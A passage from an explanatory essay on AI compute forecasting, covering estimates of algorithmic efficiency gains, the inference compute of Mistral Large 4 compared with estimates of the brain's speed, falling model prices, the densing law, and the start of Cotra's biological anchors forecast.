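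The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending such a trend from 2014 to 2023, though people often quote it for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues warned that they saw no saving of even 10,000-fold in their data. They added that early researchers probably never trained the enormous old-style models that would have revealed one. The compute used in training runs grew about a million-fold over the same years, so added compute contributed more to progress than better methods did.

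The method has other weaknesses. Developers introduced better training techniques and larger budgets at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The formula also can't distinguish better algorithms from better data, and it assumes that a technique that halves the compute for a small run also halves it for a large one.

### Removing improvements from a small model

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold saving by experiment. They trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind most current language models and lets each token draw directly on the earlier ones. The researchers replaced one modern component at a time with its older equivalent (ablation) and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

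| Modern component | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each step of the network instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the network during training, in place of plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encodings, a way to mark each token's position | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a different simple function inside the network | 1.17 times |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05 times |

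These savings overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes together, they expected a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency based on the separate results, but measured only a 1.33-fold loss. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. They expected a 21.7-fold saving from multiplying the separate gains, but measured a 7.9-fold saving.

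Their explanation is that the parts of a system are suited to one another. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine exaggerates the new engine's advantage. Wu's factors for KataGo had the opposite problem, multiplying to less than the total saving, but that total came from a comparison with another team's program.

Some improvements were hard to test at this size, so the researchers used other people's estimates for them. Mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network for each token, might reduce compute by a factor of 2, better data by a factor of 3 and better tokenisers by a factor of 1.6. Multiplying these three factors together with 7.9 gives 76, which is about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

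### A saving that grows with the size of the run

Much of the missing factor may come from a gain that grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at many sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It was 7.9-fold at an easy target, 29-fold at a harder one, and about 77-fold when they extended the curves to the compute levels of 2017. By contrast, the components added to transformers after 2017 and the newer rule for adjusting the network each saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

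Their published scaling laws show how this works. They estimated the unavoidable loss at 1.9 and fitted these curves to the rest:

transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

C is training compute in FLOP. The transformer's exponent is larger in size, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. With 1e16 FLOP, its loss above the minimum is 86.2 × 10^(−1.488), or 2.80. The LSTM reaches 2.80 when C = (39.7/2.80)^(1/0.067), which is about 1.5e17 FLOP, or 15 times as much. Repeating the calculation for larger budgets gives:

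| Transformer's budget (FLOP) | Loss above the minimum | LSTM's budget for the same loss (FLOP) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e16 | 2.80 | 1.5e17 | 15 times |
| 1e18 | 1.83 | 9.1e19 | 91 times |
| 1e20 | 1.19 | 5.4e22 | 540 times |
| 1e22 | 0.78 | 3.2e25 | 3,200 times |

Every tenfold increase in the transformer's training compute multiplies the saving by about 2.4. The transformer is the same in every row, so a researcher who compared each year's best models as compute grew would record rapid algorithmic progress even if nobody had improved the transformer.

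The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing training compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute for a bigger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, a result known as Chinchilla scaling. The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team tested but differ more in larger runs.

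Gundlach and colleagues estimate the savings for a training run of 1.3e22 FLOP, the compute level they assign to 2023. They attribute a 352-fold saving to the switch from LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's rule, 3.7-fold to Chinchilla scaling and 2.6-fold to everything else. The total is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year from 2012. The switch to transformers and Chinchilla scaling, whose savings depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in orders of magnitude. For a run of 1e16 FLOP, they estimate that a decade of progress might have saved only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold gain they assume for hardware.

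### How far the extrapolation reaches

These estimates are all based on experiments with models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. In a critique published by Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho calls the extrapolation to frontier compute levels heroic because it covers about five orders of magnitude. Only the first row of the table above is close to the range the experiments covered.

Over that distance, a small error in an exponent produces a large error in the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP, the total saving ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Their reconstruction also treats the modern transformer's advantage over the older one as a constant 1.33-fold saving, although the fitted exponents differ, at 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the older one. Using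 the two fitted curves directly would roughly double the estimated total.

The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs can perform. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on doing the same for LSTMs. If their larger LSTMs were less well tuned than the smaller ones, the measured advantage of transformers would grow with size for that reason alone. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design but acknowledge that a wider search might find better settings.

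Sanderson, Foley and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They sorted published improvements into those that help at every scale and those that help only in large runs, then tried both kinds on a small model. The first kind improved the model, while the second did nothing or made it slightly worse. All the changes of the second kind that they studied altered attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each token draws on the others. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by one of the team, adds that the largest advances in the team's survey needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

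They estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers, for training runs of around 1e19 FLOP. Gundlach's curves give a gain of about 50-fold if the LSTM uses that budget, and over 200-fold if the transformer does. Anyone comparing gains that depend on scale therefore has to state which model's budget they are using.

The exact size of the saving is uncertain, but the evidence that it depends on scale is good enough that a saving measured at the frontier can't simply be applied to hardware estimates for a small system. Suppose a small system would take an estimated 1e18 FLOP to train as an LSTM. Dividing by the 3,200-fold saving from the largest run in the table gives about 3e14 FLOP. But on the same two curves, a transformer needs 4e16 FLOP to match that LSTM, a saving of only 26-fold, so the estimate of 3e14 would be more than 100 times too low.

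The rate of efficiency improvement also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year over LSTMs but stays at 2-fold over ordinary transformers of the same period. A forecaster who starts from today's models and applies the 63% rate would count progress that those models already contain.

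### Why current estimates range from 2-fold to 60-fold a year

Researchers have also updated the yearly rate using newer models, but their estimates don't all cover the same stages of training. Ho's 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. Newer estimates use test scores, so they include some gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions or solve problems.

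*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, compares models that never took the same tests. It does this by fitting a single formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the same function as in the ImageNet formula. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope reflects how widely the questions vary in difficulty. This gives each model a single capability number, which the researchers used to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. According to Epoch AI, the main result is a 6-fold fall a year, with intervals from 2-fold to 50-fold across families of models. Two other ways of analysing the data gave 10-fold and 20-fold.

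Aaron Scher found even faster progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on risks from advanced AI. He picked a score on an index of ten benchmarks, listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. He repeated this for other scores. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold each year according to the median of the lines, and 57-fold according to a weighted average.

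Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly others can reproduce a capability after someone has reached it. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers know that the goal is possible and can train on the first model's outputs. Its speed is the right measure for predicting how soon a capability will spread to smaller companies, but it is too optimistic for predicting how much compute the first human-level system will need.

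The rates for his individual lines also vary, from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and some lines contain only two models. Ho uses GPT-5 and Grok 4 to show how so few points can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which is better explained by Grok 4 having used a lot of compute for its level of performance. If that rate continued for a year, compute requirements would fall by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million.

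One commenter on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that wasteful models like this accounted for the whole result. Scher removed two of them, and the average fell only to 44-fold while the median stayed the same. The commenter withdrew that claim but still objected that developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models do more computation for each answer, which offsets part of the compute they save in training. Even so, the commenter expected the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model's score to fall about 13-fold in a year. The two disagreed mainly about how much of the measured fall counted as better algorithms.

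Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a problem that could make even the threefold rate too high. Ho's formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. But some have better methods than others, which the data don't record, and the quality of a developer's methods influences how much compute it uses.

The effect can go in either direction. If developers with poor methods compensate by using more compute, extra compute will look less useful than it is, and a year of better methods will seem to replace more doublings of compute than it does. If the developers with the best methods also have the biggest budgets, the fit attributes some of the methods' gains to compute, and progress looks too slow. Ho writes that the correction could make estimated growth up to nine times slower and calls it "potentially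 quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own work. At a ninth of the original rate, the compute requirement would halve about every six years.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | Loss after pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Tested methods plus mixture-of-experts, extrapolated to frontier budgets |
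| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | Combined benchmark scores, with some post-training |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | Catching up with a capability that already exists |

Ho's best guess in 2026 was that compute requirements for all of training fall 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. He said that his guess might change from day to day, and the evidence does seem that unsettled. Requirements at the frontier almost certainly fall by some multiple each year, but none of these estimates is precise enough to compound over a decade.

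### Better data

Ho also noticed that a rate of 10-fold a year is hard to reconcile with how little the networks have changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should be about a million times more efficient. Its mixture-of-experts design and newer versions of several components are far from enough to explain such a large gain.

Ho thinks that much of the difference comes from data, and credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for this. Early language models learned from raw web pages. Developers now filter and rebalance that text, and generate new text aimed at the tasks they want the model to do well. Ho estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

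Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, made this way, kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Someone starting from nothing would have to train both models, which would take 103% of BERT's compute. Distillation therefore can't reduce the hardware needed for the first system with a given ability, although it can greatly reduce the compute needed to train later systems with that ability. Ordinary filtering doesn't have this limitation, because it doesn't require a more capable model to exist already.

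The evidence that better data is the main cause is incomplete. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of web datasets, in which the compute a model needed to learn from most of the older ones differed by less than a factor of 3. The researchers who made the comparison claimed a 10-fold gain for their own new dataset, however. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and artificial text still found very fast progress. In support of the data explanation, Ho points out that models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain this more easily than gains that depend on larger training runs.

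Like the ready-made inputs of a chess program, curated text contains work done in advance, and developers can share its cost among many models.

### Training a GPT-2-class model as fast as possible

A direct way to look for savings in small training runs is to keep the same small target for years. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has become such a target. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, compete to train a model of this class in the shortest time. Tom Cunningham and colleagues state in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) that the time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026.

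This is about 2.5-fold a year, close to Ho's rate, although the target never got harder. It is also much more than Gundlach's experiments would suggest. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't have contributed, and the newer components that Gundlach and colleagues tested reduced compute by a combined factor of only 1.33.

But the 700-fold figure is a saving in time, and chips also became faster. Cunningham and colleagues credit all of it to algorithms without giving a source or a breakdown. If the two runs used hardware of equal cost, and price-performance doubled every two years, better hardware would account for a factor of about 11. Software would account for the remaining factor of about 60, or 1.8-fold a year. A contest in which all entrants use the same machine can separate the two properly, because only software can improve the time.

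Even without better hardware, training time can fall by more than the number of operations. FlashAttention, for example, computes the attention step faster without changing the number of FLOP, so it shortens a training run but doesn't count as an efficiency gain by Gundlach's measure. Contestants can also tune every setting to one target, and OpenAI's original run may have been as wasteful as AlexNet was. These differences probably explain part of the gap between 60 and 1.33, but nobody has published an accounting of how much.

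METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, interviewed contributors to the contest and estimated that each 1% speed-up takes about $2,500 of human labour. Halving the training time would take about 70 such speed-ups, or about $175,000, if the cost of each stayed the same. METR also had AI agents work on the problem. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but mostly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run.

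### Did developers look only for methods that suit large runs?

Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. They write that Gundlach's team showed this conclusively, but that is too strong a claim for an extrapolation from such small models. They suggest that the pattern may reflect what developers were looking for. Companies expected their budgets to keep growing, so they had good reason to look for methods that would help most in bigger runs. A group with a permanently fixed budget would have no use for such methods and no way to test them, so it would look for ways to get more from small runs, as some academic laboratories already do.

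Economists call this directed technical change: inventors find improvements where they have an incentive to look. If this explains the pattern, the modest savings measured in small models reflect research aimed at large models, and don't show how little compute a small system could need. The GPT-2 contest supports this view somewhat, because people who worked on a small model did find large improvements.

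The experiments by Gundlach's and Sanderson's teams can't rule it out, because both tested methods that had become important in developing large models. A technique that helped only small models would probably have dropped out of use as training runs grew, so neither team would have had a reason to include it.

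## Running language models, set against the brain's estimated speed

Estimates of the brain's speed are run-time figures, so they should be compared with the compute a trained language model uses while running. Anyone can calculate this with a few multiplications if the developer has published the model's size.

### Two operations per parameter

A language model's parameters, or weights, are numbers arranged in large tables. The program represents each token as a list of numbers, multiplies each weight by one number from the list, and adds the result to a running total. Processing a token therefore takes about 2 FLOP per weight, one for the multiplication and one for the addition. Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, and only these active parameters count toward the compute estimate.

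Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has about a trillion parameters. Gerke, in *Large 4*, reported 49 billion active parameters when the preview came out in October 2026. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the documentation for the downloadable version, released later that month, gives 52 billion. With the later figure:

- 5.2e10 active parameters × 2 FLOP = about 1e11 FLOP per token
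- 1e11 FLOP × 10 tokens a second = 1e12 FLOP/s

Ten tokens make about seven English words, so a model generating ten tokens per second produces words roughly three times as fast as people talk. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 1e15 FLOP/s, is a thousand times the 1e12 FLOP/s the model uses at that speed. The range he finds plausible runs from 10 to 100,000 times the model's figure.

### Long texts and long reasoning

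The 2-FLOP rule leaves out most of the work of attention, in which the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. The rule misses these comparisons because they don't involve any weights, and the compute they need grows with the length of the text.

ApX, a site that lists model specifications, gives the dimensions of the previous model, Mistral Large 3. It has 61 layers, each with 128 attention heads that work on lists of 128 numbers. For every earlier token, a head does 128 multiplications and additions to score how relevant that token is, and another 128 to mix in its content. That makes 512 FLOP per head, and 512 × 128 × 61 is about 4 million FLOP for each earlier token. If Large 4 has similar dimensions, the totals are:

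| Earlier tokens | Attention, FLOP per new token | Total, FLOP per new token | Brain estimate divided by the model's FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4e9 | 1.1e11 | 900 |
| 26,000 | 1e11 | 2.1e11 | 480 |
| 100,000 | 4e11 | 5e11 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 4e12 | 4.1e12 | 24 |

Large 4 accepts at most a million tokens. At that length the thousandfold gap has nearly closed, but much of the compute goes toward keeping track of the exact wording of 700,000 words, which people can't do.

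By the same arithmetic, a language model uses about 3e16 FLOP to read a book of 100,000 tokens. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would perform that much computation in 30 seconds. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about five hours to read the book, which at the same rate is 1.8e19 FLOP, or 600 times as much as the model uses.

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes how such models become more accurate on many tasks the longer they think. Longer reasoning raises the compute per answer, even if the model writes at the same speed. With 20,000 tokens of reasoning, Large 4 would use about 3e15 FLOP, as much as the brain would use in three seconds at its estimated speed. That is still less compute than a person would use, by the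 same estimate, if they needed a minute to solve the problem.

The gap can narrow on longer tasks. In OpenAI's own simulations, its *GPT-6 Astra* took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work, and scored 72.6%. A brain would perform 2.4e18 operations in 40 minutes. A model like Large 4 would have to process about 23 million tokens to use that many operations, or about 5 million if each token followed 100,000 others. An agent that makes many attempts in parallel could process that many tokens.

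### What the model can and can't do

The thousandfold gap is informative only if the model does work comparable to the brain's. Large 4 does some work that normally takes a specialist. Mistral reports that it solved 18 of 19 hacking challenges within 40 minutes. On Automationbench, a test of multi-step tasks, it succeeded 59.9% of the time, up from 6.3% for its predecessor, though Gerke notes that independent tests have yet to confirm that jump. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that it scored only 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model has to finish a job by typing commands.

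The strongest models do better, but still fall short of a good employee. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which covers somewhat older models, reports scores of 60 to 90% on tests in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. AI agents failed about one in three attempts on structured tests. The best model read analog clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

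The comparison also mixes evidence from different models. We can calculate the compute for Large 4, but Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models come closest to skilled people, don't publish parameter counts. If one of their models had ten times as many active parameters as Large 4, it would use 1e13 FLOP/s at the same writing speed, a hundredth of the brain estimate.

Large 4 also doesn't learn as it runs, but adding learning would only roughly triple the compute, as with image classifiers. Its other missing abilities matter more, because nobody knows how much compute they would take. So Large 4 is good evidence that 1e12 FLOP/s is enough for fluent language and a fair amount of technical work, but not that it is enough for a whole job.

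### Engineering shortcuts

Developers use several techniques to make models cheaper to run, but only some of them reduce the number of operations:

| Technique | FLOP per token | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Fewer | All the weights still have to be stored |
| Low-precision numbers | Same | Less storage and less data to read |
| Distillation into a smaller model | Fewer | Less storage and less data to read |
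| Stored intermediate results | Far fewer | More storage |
| One set of weights for many users | Same | Less data to read per token |

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of small networks called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts, and the program runs only the highest-scoring ones and adds up their outputs. Large 4 has 128 experts and runs four of them, plus one that it always uses. In Large 3, each expert has about 88 million weights per layer, so each token uses about 440 million of a layer's roughly 11 billion expert weights.

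Although Large 4 uses a nineteenth of its weights, it isn't necessarily 19 times more efficient than an ordinary (dense) model, because a dense model of the same ability would probably need far fewer than a trillion parameters. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compares the price and accuracy of open-weight models, which anyone can download, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Dense models gave the best value at low accuracy but levelled off at about 60% correct, and mixture-of-experts models gave better value above that. The researchers suggest that experts stop being useful below a certain size, but warn that the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had other advantages. Designers can still go well below the size of Large 4, since Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* describes a model with the same number of experts and only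 119 billion parameters.

Low precision means storing each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The program does the same number of multiplications, but it reads a quarter as much data, and chips can do more of these simpler multiplications per second. Lautier puts the 4-bit version of Large 4 at about 610 gigabytes and says that Mistral asks for four data-centre chips to run it. A single V100 could do 1e12 FLOP/s with a hundredth of its capacity, so the four chips are used for their memory and reading speed, and to serve many users. Others have compressed the model to 233 gigabytes, but nobody has published how much ability it loses.

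Distillation saves run-time compute because the smaller model has fewer active parameters, and halving their number halves the FLOP per token.

Attention uses two lists of numbers for every earlier token in each head. These lists don't change as the text grows, so the program also stores them for reuse. Otherwise it would have to process the whole text again for each new token, which would take about 1e15 FLOP instead of 1.4e11 for the 10,001st token. The 2-FLOP rule already includes this saving, so a forecaster can't deduct it again.

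With Large 3's dimensions, the store for a million tokens would take about 2 terabytes at one byte per number. ApX's specifications include a compressed form with 512 numbers per layer, which would need only about 31 gigabytes. But working directly on the compressed lists takes about four times as many attention operations, because each head then handles 512 numbers instead of 128. At a million tokens, the brain estimate would then be only about six times the model's compute. Engineers may accept the extra operations because memory is often scarcer than arithmetic.

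Serving many users at once also saves memory traffic. To write one token for one user, the chips read 52 billion weights, or 26 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and do only about 4 FLOP per byte. The gaming card in Byrnes's estimate can do about 80 FLOP in the time it takes to read a byte, so a chip with the same ratio of compute to memory speed would be idle 95% of the time. If it used each weight for 20 users before reading the next, it could stay busy. Mixture of experts makes this harder, because 20 users' tokens may need up to 80 different experts in a layer.

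Mistral's price for Large 4 depends on this kind of sharing. At $2.10 per million output tokens, generating ten tokens a second costs about 8 cents an hour, far less than renting four data-centre chips. Brains can't share this way because each needs its own synapses. A comment on the LessWrong post *Brain Efficiency* claims that about 1,000 graphics chips could already run 1,000 copies of one brain-sized network. That averages one chip per copy, but no single chip would have to hold the whole network.

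Epoch AI now rates AI chips with an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. By that measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### The densing law

Models have also become smaller at a fixed level of ability. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this with what they call capability density:

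density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ parameters the model has

For example, a 2-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. To build the reference scale, the researchers trained models with 5 million to 828 million parameters and fitted a curve that predicts loss from a model's size and training data. These models were too weak to score above chance on most tests, so the researchers used larger public models to work out how loss translates into test scores.

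They then calculated the density of 29 open models on five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density grew exponentially, with ln(density) rising by 0.007 per day, so it doubled about every 99 days and increased about 13-fold each year. For example, the 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM came out four months after Mistral-7B and matched it with 35% of the parameters. Some of the researchers work for the company behind MiniCPM.

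For dense models, a 13-fold fall in parameters is also a 13-fold fall in FLOP per token. But some of that reduction comes from using more compute in training. Xiao and colleagues assume that the reference model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, regardless of how much text the tested model was trained on. A developer can therefore raise a small model's density just by training it for longer.

The trend also can't continue for long at a fixed level of ability. Two years at this rate would shrink a 7-billion-parameter model to about 40 million parameters, which seems too few to hold all the knowledge stored in the original.

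### Prices at a fixed score

Gundlach and colleagues measured prices instead of sizes, which let them include models whose sizes are secret. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, using archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

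The price fell 5.3-fold a year for GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year for competition mathematics. For software engineering the estimate was 4.7-fold, but the interval included the possibility of no fall.

To separate the causes, they looked at open-weight models. Any company can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. For GPQA Diamond, the results were:

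| Source of the fall | Yearly factor |
|---|---|
| Competition (all models compared with open-weight models) | 1.15 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 |
| Software | 3.2 |
| Total | 5.3 |

The hardware factor may be slightly too high. Gundlach and colleagues assume that costs fall by 30% a year, but the title of the analysis they cite refers to a 30% rise in performance per dollar. A 30% rise would make the hardware factor 1.3 and the software factor 3.5.

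Restricting the analysis to the best models affects the result much more. Across all open-weight models, the price for a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the hardware gain alone. The threefold rate therefore applies to the best available models, and a typical new model may be no more efficient than an old one.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats this threefold rate as agreeing with the similar estimates for training. But the 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8, so a wide range of training estimates would agree with it. The software factor also includes more than savings in FLOP, because low precision and better sharing between users lower prices without removing any operations.

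How fast prices fall also depends on the level of ability. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

### Why the best models still cost more

While reaching a fixed score became cheaper, the price of running the record-holding model on each benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. New records came from larger models that reasoned for longer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that scores on GPQA Diamond would have risen about half as fast if the price of a run had stayed the same.

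In an extreme case from December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people usually solve in minutes. At Large 4's price, $3,000 would buy about 1.5e20 FLOP. Even if OpenAI got only a hundredth as many operations per dollar, o3 would have used 1.5e18 FLOP per puzzle, which equals 25 minutes of computation at the brain's estimated speed. o3 may well have used more compute on those puzzles than a person's brain does.

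Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that run costs are rising mostly because tasks are getting longer. It finds that on tasks the best models complete half the time, they cost about 3% as much as human labour, and that this share hasn't risen. This is good evidence against the worry that AI labour is becoming unaffordable, although someone still has to find and redo the failed half. The costs of record runs matter more for hardware forecasts, because a new ability is usually most expensive when it first appears.

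Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall in prices than Gundlach and colleagues did. Zhu estimated each model's capability from many benchmarks and calculated how the price per token changed at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, this price fell by about 40% (1.7-fold) a year, with an interval of 10% to 59%. The whole fall came from better models entering the market at similar prices, and the price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

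But people pay for finished work, and cheaper tokens may not save them money if the model needs ten times as many. The first version of Zhu's paper, in August 2026, included a result on the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew it in the November revision. The price rose or fell depending on the method, and every interval included zero. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months.

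In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, the underlying work tracks the cheapest way to complete a task at a given level, across models and reasoning settings. Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models on that price frontier, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold figure. Forecasters who want to know the least compute a task needs should track the cheapest method, as Epoch AI does, but prices alone can't show how much of the fall came from fewer operations.

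### Breadth and borrowed training

One objection to all these measurements is that small models match large ones on benchmarks without matching their range of abilities. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks.

But developers can tune a small model for well-known tests, and the questions may leak into its training data. Zhu checked nine older benchmarks and found that six worked differently for models from different years, a pattern consistent with leaks. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models but reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 40% to about 29%. The densing law is based on five public benchmarks, none of which involves long projects or images. A fair test would compare a new small model with the older large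 model it supposedly matches, on varied tasks written after both models were released. Without such a test, the 13-fold rate applies only to those five benchmarks, and the rate for general ability is probably lower.

A distilled model also depends on the large model that taught it, but its run-time compute can still fairly be compared with the brain's because the large model doesn't have to run again. However, distillation may not be an efficient way to make a small model. Xiao and colleagues compared several models with versions shrunk by distillation or by deleting weights, and the smaller versions usually had a lower density. This suggests that the densest models got their density more from good training than from compression, though their training text may include a larger model's output.

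As with Bostrom's simplified brain modules, a forecaster estimating when human-level AI could first run should use the compute of the large model that first reaches that level. The small model's compute applies only to later years.

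## Human learning as a benchmark, and the forecasts built on it

Large 4 runs on far less compute than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, but comparing how machines and brains learn gives the opposite result. A brain learns while it runs, so the compute that produced an adult's abilities is the brain's speed multiplied by the person's age. Epoch AI describes a convention that counts from birth to age 32, or about 1e9 seconds:

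- 1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

Epoch AI also estimates that xAI used about 5e26 FLOP to train Grok 4, its 2025 language model. That is 500 times as much, or 16,000 years of computation at the brain's estimated speed.

This counts against the claim that engineered systems already beat the brain, at least in learning. Carlsmith's plausible range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s gives lifetime totals of 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP, all below Grok 4's. A person would use more than Grok 4 only if the brain's speed were above 5e17 FLOP/s. The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction, since the same range puts it anywhere from 5-fold to 50,000-fold. Grok 4 also learned different things from a person. It absorbed more facts than anyone could in 32 years but did not learn physical tasks such as cooking a meal.

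Most of the excess comes from the amount of data. A person who took in ten tokens of language every second for 32 years, which is more than anyone does, would take in 1e10 tokens. Training a model with Large 4's 52 billion active parameters on that much text would take 6 × 5.2e10 × 1e10, or about 3e21 FLOP, 300 times less than the compute for a human lifetime. Developers use trillions of tokens because a model trained on so little text would be far less capable. The comparison is a little unfair because the model gets no sights or sounds with its text, but a person clearly learns more from each sentence.

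### Does evolution's work belong in the count?

A newborn's brain already has a layout, learning rules and some instincts shaped by natural selection. The figure of 1e24 FLOP leaves out the computation done by every animal in that evolutionary history. If that computation belongs in the count, training Grok 4 took very little compute by comparison.

The genome can't have passed on much detailed knowledge, though. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts the genome's capacity at no more than about 1e9 bits, while the brain has at least 1e14 synapses. At one bit per synapse, the genome could set at most about one connection in 100,000. Evolution therefore mostly contributed a good method of learning, and people had to learn nearly everything else.

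The 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 also excludes the search for a good method, because its developers relied on decades of other people's experiments, including many failed ones. Comparing one lifetime with one training run therefore omits the search on both sides. This is the right comparison for estimating how much compute a run will take once researchers have a good method, but predicting when they will find that method requires accounting for the search as well. Researchers can reason about what to try next, so their search should need far less computation than natural selection did.

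### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast built on such figures is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute this would take with 2020 methods, lowered the requirement each year to allow for better algorithms, and compared it with how much compute developers would be able to buy.

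Nobody knew the 2020 requirement, so Cotra spread her probability over six guesses, which she called anchors. These are four of them, with her median for each:

| Anchor | Assumption | Training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a human's learning up to adulthood | 1e28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network somewhat larger than the brain learns from quick feedback | 1e31 |
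| Genome | The system has about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3e33 |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same kind of network learns from feedback that takes years | 1e38 |

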